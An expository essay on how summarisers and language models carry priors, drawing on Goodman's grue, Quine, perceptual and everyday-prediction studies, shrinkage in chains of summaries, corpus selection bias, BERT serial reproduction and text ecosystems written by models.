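The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that evidence alone does not settle what to expect. Call a thing grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well but lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2050 or later. Mentioning a date doesn't rule out "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2050, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green".

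Similarly, nine stories that fit the rule "sharing helps" also fit the rule "sharing helps before 2050 and harms afterwards".

Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem is a related result about similarity. Four texts (the island, bridge and bakery stories and a bread recipe) can form 2⁴ = 16 groups, including the empty one. If every group counts as a property that its members share, any two texts share exactly four properties, so the island story has as much in common with the recipe as with the bridge story. We can call the two stories more alike only if some properties, such as being about cooperation, count for more than others, such as being about either an island or bread.

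In machine learning, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied attempts to recover the separate factors behind a set of data without any labels. They proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data. A simple case conveys the reason. Suppose two independent factors, the severity of the hardship (a) and the amount of cooperation (b), determine every story, and each follows a standard bell curve. Define two new factors:

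u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The blends u and v are also independent and follow standard bell curves, and a and b can be calculated from them. A model built on u and v can therefore produce the same stories with the same probabilities, so no number of stories could show whether the separate factors are hardship and cooperation or two blends of them. Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents over the same parts carry the same information does not settle this, because u and v together carry the same information as a and b.

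These results do not show how much a summary also depends on its source. A rule that rounds every number to the nearest ten and a rule that always writes 50 are both biased, but only the first preserves any information about the starting number.

### How a bias could come to fit the world

If every summariser has a bias, it matters where the bias came from. *Natural Kinds* (Quine, 1969) connects Goodman's puzzle with what Quine called our innate flair for natural kinds. People expect emeralds to stay green because green things seem more alike to them than grue things do. Quine used natural selection to explain why this feeling should be any guide to emeralds. He argued that our sense of similarity is presumably a product of evolution, so far as it fits nature well enough for simple predictions to succeed (reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Training has a comparable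 effect on a language model, since groupings that predict the next word badly tend not to last.

Quine went further in a note that Hubálek (2025) quotes, writing that natural selection "dissolves realism and idealism into each other". Realism here is roughly the view that categories are in the world, and idealism the view that the mind supplies them. If the mind has its categories because they fit the world, the two views no longer compete. But in the same note, Quine wrote that similarity is "projected on the world from our associations".

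Quine's argument relies on biology to justify a sense of similarity that biologists themselves rely on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he accepted this kind of circularity because he thought nothing outside science could justify science.

Quine's account also contains a reason to keep the distinction. He thought people outgrow their innate sense of similarity and scientists replace it with standards drawn from theory, as when they class whales with mammals instead of fish. They can do this only if observations sometimes conflict with what people expect, because a bias would never improve if people interpreted every observation to fit it.

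### Measuring the prior and the world separately

The best evidence that a prior can match the world comes from vision. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a review, describes an experiment in which five people compared the average tilt of two arrays of small striped patches. In one array every patch had the same tilt, and in the other the tilts varied, which made the average harder to judge. People perceived the varied array as closer to vertical or horizontal than the uniform one, by as much as 12 degrees. The experimenters worked out which prior would produce these errors, then separately measured the tilt of edges in photographs of natural scenes. Both distributions peaked at vertical and horizontal, and the peaks were similar in height.

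*The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* reports a similar comparison using brain measurements as well as people's judgements. The comparison depends on the assumption that the brain uses its limited capacity efficiently. Other visual priors are harder to check. People tend to see uncertain movement as slow, but researchers have trouble measuring how fast images usually move across the retina, because the speed depends on how the eyes, head and body move.

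Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, made the same kind of comparison for everyday judgements. They gave 350 students a quantity so far and asked for the total. For example, if a film has taken $40 million, how much will it take altogether? The best answer depends on how such totals vary:

- A few films earn enormous sums, so the best guess is about one and a half times the takings so far.
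- Lifespans cluster around 75 years, so the best guess stays near 75 until the person approaches that age.
- For terms in the US House of Representatives, the best guess is the time served so far plus a constant.

The students' median answers followed all three patterns. For five of the eight quantities that Griffiths and Tenenbaum analysed, the answers were indistinguishable from the best predictions based on real data.

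People also predicted how long callers spend on hold. Researchers disagreed about the true distribution of these times, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum reversed the method and inferred it from people's answers, assuming that their predictions were close to optimal. A power law fitted best, under which someone who has waited three minutes should expect to wait about four in total. Griffiths and Tenenbaum noted that this agrees with some recent analyses of queues.

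That assumption fails for the pharaohs, whose reigns people overestimate. The students correctly added a roughly constant number of years to the reign so far. But they thought a typical reign lasted 30 years, which implies adding 12.4 years, whereas the real data imply adding 6.5. A similar error in the answers about waiting on hold would have gone unnoticed, because there was no agreed distribution to compare them with.

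The match may also hold for the group of students but not for any one of them. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) ask whether the wisdom belongs to individuals or crowds, in a reply also called *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*. The median of many answers can fit the world even if nobody's own prior does. A language model is a single summariser, but it has learned from the writing of a very large crowd, so it is not obvious whether it is more like an individual or a crowd.

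### One step towards the average, and many

Even a prior that matches the world perfectly describes what is usual, while a source text describes one case. Suppose the potato harvests of many villages centre on 100 sacks with a standard deviation of 20. A reporter estimates the harvest of one village at 140 sacks, and such estimates also have errors with a standard deviation of 20. Because the villages vary as much as the reports err, the best estimate of the true harvest is halfway between the report and the average, or 120:

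estimate = 100 + k × (report − 100), with k = 20²/(20² + 20²) = ½

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. Now suppose a second summariser reads "120 sacks", treats it as a new report and shrinks it again, which gives 110. A third gets 105. After n steps, the average squared error across all villages is

(1 − k)² × 20² + k² × 20², with k = (½)ⁿ

The first term is the error from ignoring what is unusual about a village, and the second is what remains of the reporter's error. The typical errors below are the square roots of these averages. The last column applies if the villages in the reports average 140 sacks, which makes the prior 40 sacks too low.

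| Steps | Estimate from a report of 140 | Typical error if the prior is right | Typical error if the prior is 40 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 120 | 14.1 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 110 | 15.8 | 33.9 |
| 3 | 105 | 17.7 | 39.2 |
| Many | 100 | 20.0 | 44.7 |

If the prior is right, the first step makes the estimates much more accurate, and every further step makes them worse. After many steps, the typical error is the same as at the start, so an experimenter who measured only average accuracy could not tell a chain that copied every report from one that wrote "100 sacks" for every village. After seven steps, the gap between the estimate and the average has shrunk from 40 to 0.3. A summary rounded to whole sacks would then give 100 for any original report from 37 to 163.

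The later steps make the estimate less accurate because each summariser applies the prior to a figure that already includes it. Chains of Bayesian learners converge to their prior for a similar reason. If the first summariser had written "probably 120 sacks, allowing for the usual harvest", the second should have left the figure unchanged.

So the objection is right about villages in general but wrong about this village. The end of the chain can be accurate about the world and still be independent of the source. A reader gets a correct answer about villages in general from it, but would have got the same answer without any report, and learns nothing about this village.

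With these spreads, even one step helps only if the prior's centre is within about 28 sacks of the true average.

### What the corpus records

The accuracy of a language model's prior depends on what people write about. Suppose that, of 1,000 villages in trouble, 400 recover and 600 empty out. Writers write about half the villages that recover but only one in twelve of those that empty out, perhaps because few people stay to tell the story. That makes 200 stories of recovery and 50 of decline. A model that assigns recovery a probability of 80% matches the stories exactly, although only 40% of the villages recovered.

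The stories are still evidence about the villages for anyone who knows how often each kind of village gets a story. The odds in the stories are 4 to 1 in favour of recovery. Villages that recover are 6 times as likely to get a story, so dividing these odds by 6 gives the true odds of 2 to 3. For most subjects, nobody knows how often each kind of case gets written about.

Conklin notes in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that information is lost twice before training begins, because people write down only part of what they know and developers train models on only part of what people put on the internet. He adds that the internet over-represents certain languages, communities, topics and periods.

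A prior can also be out of date, reflecting a past environment rather than the current one. *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* describes classic experiments in which kittens grew up seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines. They later behaved as if they were blind to lines in the other direction, and this bias persisted even after years of normal vision.

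### Comparing a model with its training text

Researchers can test part of the objection by comparing a model's prior with the text it learned from. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) did this with BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. A program hid one randomly chosen word in a sentence, had BERT fill the gap, and repeated this many times. In theory, such a chain converges to BERT's prior.

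They collected 5,000 sentences, each 11 tokens long, and compared them with sentences of the same length from Wikipedia and a collection of books, the two sources of BERT's training text. Word frequency rankings in the two sets had a correlation of 0.75, or 0.83 for words that occurred more than ten times. BERT used slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions, and its sentences were a little simpler. The correlation was only 0.48 when the researchers used a different sampling method with the same model, so the sampling method affects how much of the corpus a chain recovers.

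The match was also closer for words than for sense. More than 1,000 people rated how natural the sentences were, from 0 to 100. Short sentences from the chains scored about 10 points lower than sentences from Wikipedia, and longer ones did worse. One sentence from the chains read, "The newspaper is published weekly and biannually". Chains that started from Wikipedia sentences became steadily less natural as they ran.

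Yamakoshi and colleagues also found that the most stable sentences were not the most typical. Once a chain produced "Papua New Guinea", it was unlikely to change any of the three words, because the other two made each one almost certain. Some chains stayed at the same sentence for 5,000 rounds. An experimenter looking for fixed points would have collected these sentences, but the researchers wanted to avoid them, so their program occasionally erased the whole sentence and started again.

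Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, studied newer models with the information bottleneck. Let X be the preceding text, Y the text that follows, and Z the model's internal representation. They score a model by

optimality = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

A score near 1 means that almost every bit the model keeps about the preceding text also helps to predict what follows. During training, OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, first gained information about the following text. It then lost information about the preceding text and moved towards the optimal limit. The 1-billion-parameter version went through the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the limit. Across 47 open models, the correlation between this score and results on six benchmarks was 0.52.

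This supports the idea that training produces an efficient record of text. But the estimates cover at most four tokens of context, and most reported results use single tokens, so they concern local wording rather than what usually happens to villages. Conklin and colleagues also measured efficiency on a broad sample of web pages, so a model could score perfectly and still reproduce every imbalance in those pages. They found that each model compresses differently, probably because training data and methods differ, so the models don't all share a single record.

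Post-training changes the prior again. Conklin and colleagues measured how much information a model's representations contained about which of two answers human raters had preferred. Post-training could increase this information while barely changing how much the model kept about its input. They conclude that the first stage of training produces the broad compression and that post-training changes its contents. In his essay, Conklin describes this as a change in what counts as distortion. Part of the prior can therefore reflect the raters' taste. If raters like hopeful endings, a model may come to favour "A community overcomes hardship by working together" even if the training text and the villages stay the same.

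### When models write the corpus

A prior can match its corpus closely while the corpus comes to reflect the world less accurately. This could happen if models write a growing share of the text that later models learn from. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out the mathematics for n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it.

The simplest effect is *drift*. If a word has frequency p and a model writes M new words, the word is missing from the new text with probability (1 − p)^M. The same formula applies to stories. Suppose 1% of village stories are about one person, like Marta, who was right when everyone else was wrong. If a model that has learned this proportion writes the next 200 stories, there is a 13% chance that none is of this kind. If that happens and the new stories completely replace the old ones, the next model has no examples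 of this kind to learn from.

Drift does not favour any particular moral, because the expected share of each kind of story stays the same from one generation to the next. But if models keep replacing the whole collection, a kind of story that starts at 1% has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing and otherwise takes over the collection. Either way, its final share no longer reflects how often such things happen.

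*Selection* is different because it depends on what people and programs publish. Suppose editors are 1.2 times as likely to publish a story if the village recovers, and each generation of models reproduces the published proportions exactly. If the village recovers in half the stories at first, it recovers in 86% of them after ten generations.

Selection can also preserve structure. Riis shows that if the published text merely reflects what is already common, it eventually contains only patterns that a short-context model can reproduce. Longer patterns can persist if publication rewards quality or correctness. In one calculation, the difference between the published text and what a short-context model could produce settled at 2.57 bits with such rewards and fell almost to zero without them. Tests for computer code and proof checkers for mathematics make it possible to reward correctness directly.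 A story about a village has no such check, so editors may just reinforce what readers already like.

Riis also proves that a later model trained to predict the next word will learn the statistics of the published text, as far as its design allows. A comparison like the one with BERT would therefore show a good match however far the text had moved from the world. Riis claims only that the same training objective pulls today's models towards whatever has been published, not that they behave like n-gram models.

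### Sources about events after training

Texts about events after a model's training ended are most useful where something has changed, because the model's general expectations are then out of date.

Suppose that in the training text, city councils approved 70% of plans to renovate libraries. After the training ends, money runs short and councils approve only 40%. An experimenter collects news reports about votes from both periods, runs a chain of summaries from each report, and checks whether the final summary gives the right result. She could expect the following:

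| What the chain does | Summaries that report approval | Correct for earlier votes | Correct for later votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the result in the report | 70% earlier, 40% later | 100% | 100% |
| Reports approval 70% of the time, whatever the report | 70% | 58% | 46% |
| Always reports approval | 100% | 70% | 40% |

For the earlier votes, the first two chains both report approval at the true rate. If the experimenter checked only this rate, she would conclude that the second chain describes the world accurately, and in aggregate it does. The later votes separate the two chains because the second still reports the old rate. Checking each summary against the report it came from separates them in both periods.

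She can also reverse the result in some of the later reports so that they contradict the model's prior. The model cannot remember the real result of a later vote, so any consistent change towards approval must come from its general expectations.

The date when training ended can be hard to establish. A developer may give a date for the main training text but use newer material in post-training, and a model with a search tool can look up the result. Some events can also be predicted from earlier reports, such as a library reopening on a date the city announced years before. The experimenter can check for these problems by asking the model about each event without showing it the report, then drop the events where it does better than it could from the old rate alone.

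Such sources are also useful only until models are trained on them. The training data of a 2026 model probably includes many of the 2024 news articles that Mohamed and colleagues used in their translation chains. Later articles have a different drawback, because a language model may have helped to write them. Even if an article reports an event too recent to be in any model's training data, its style may be one that every model predicts well.
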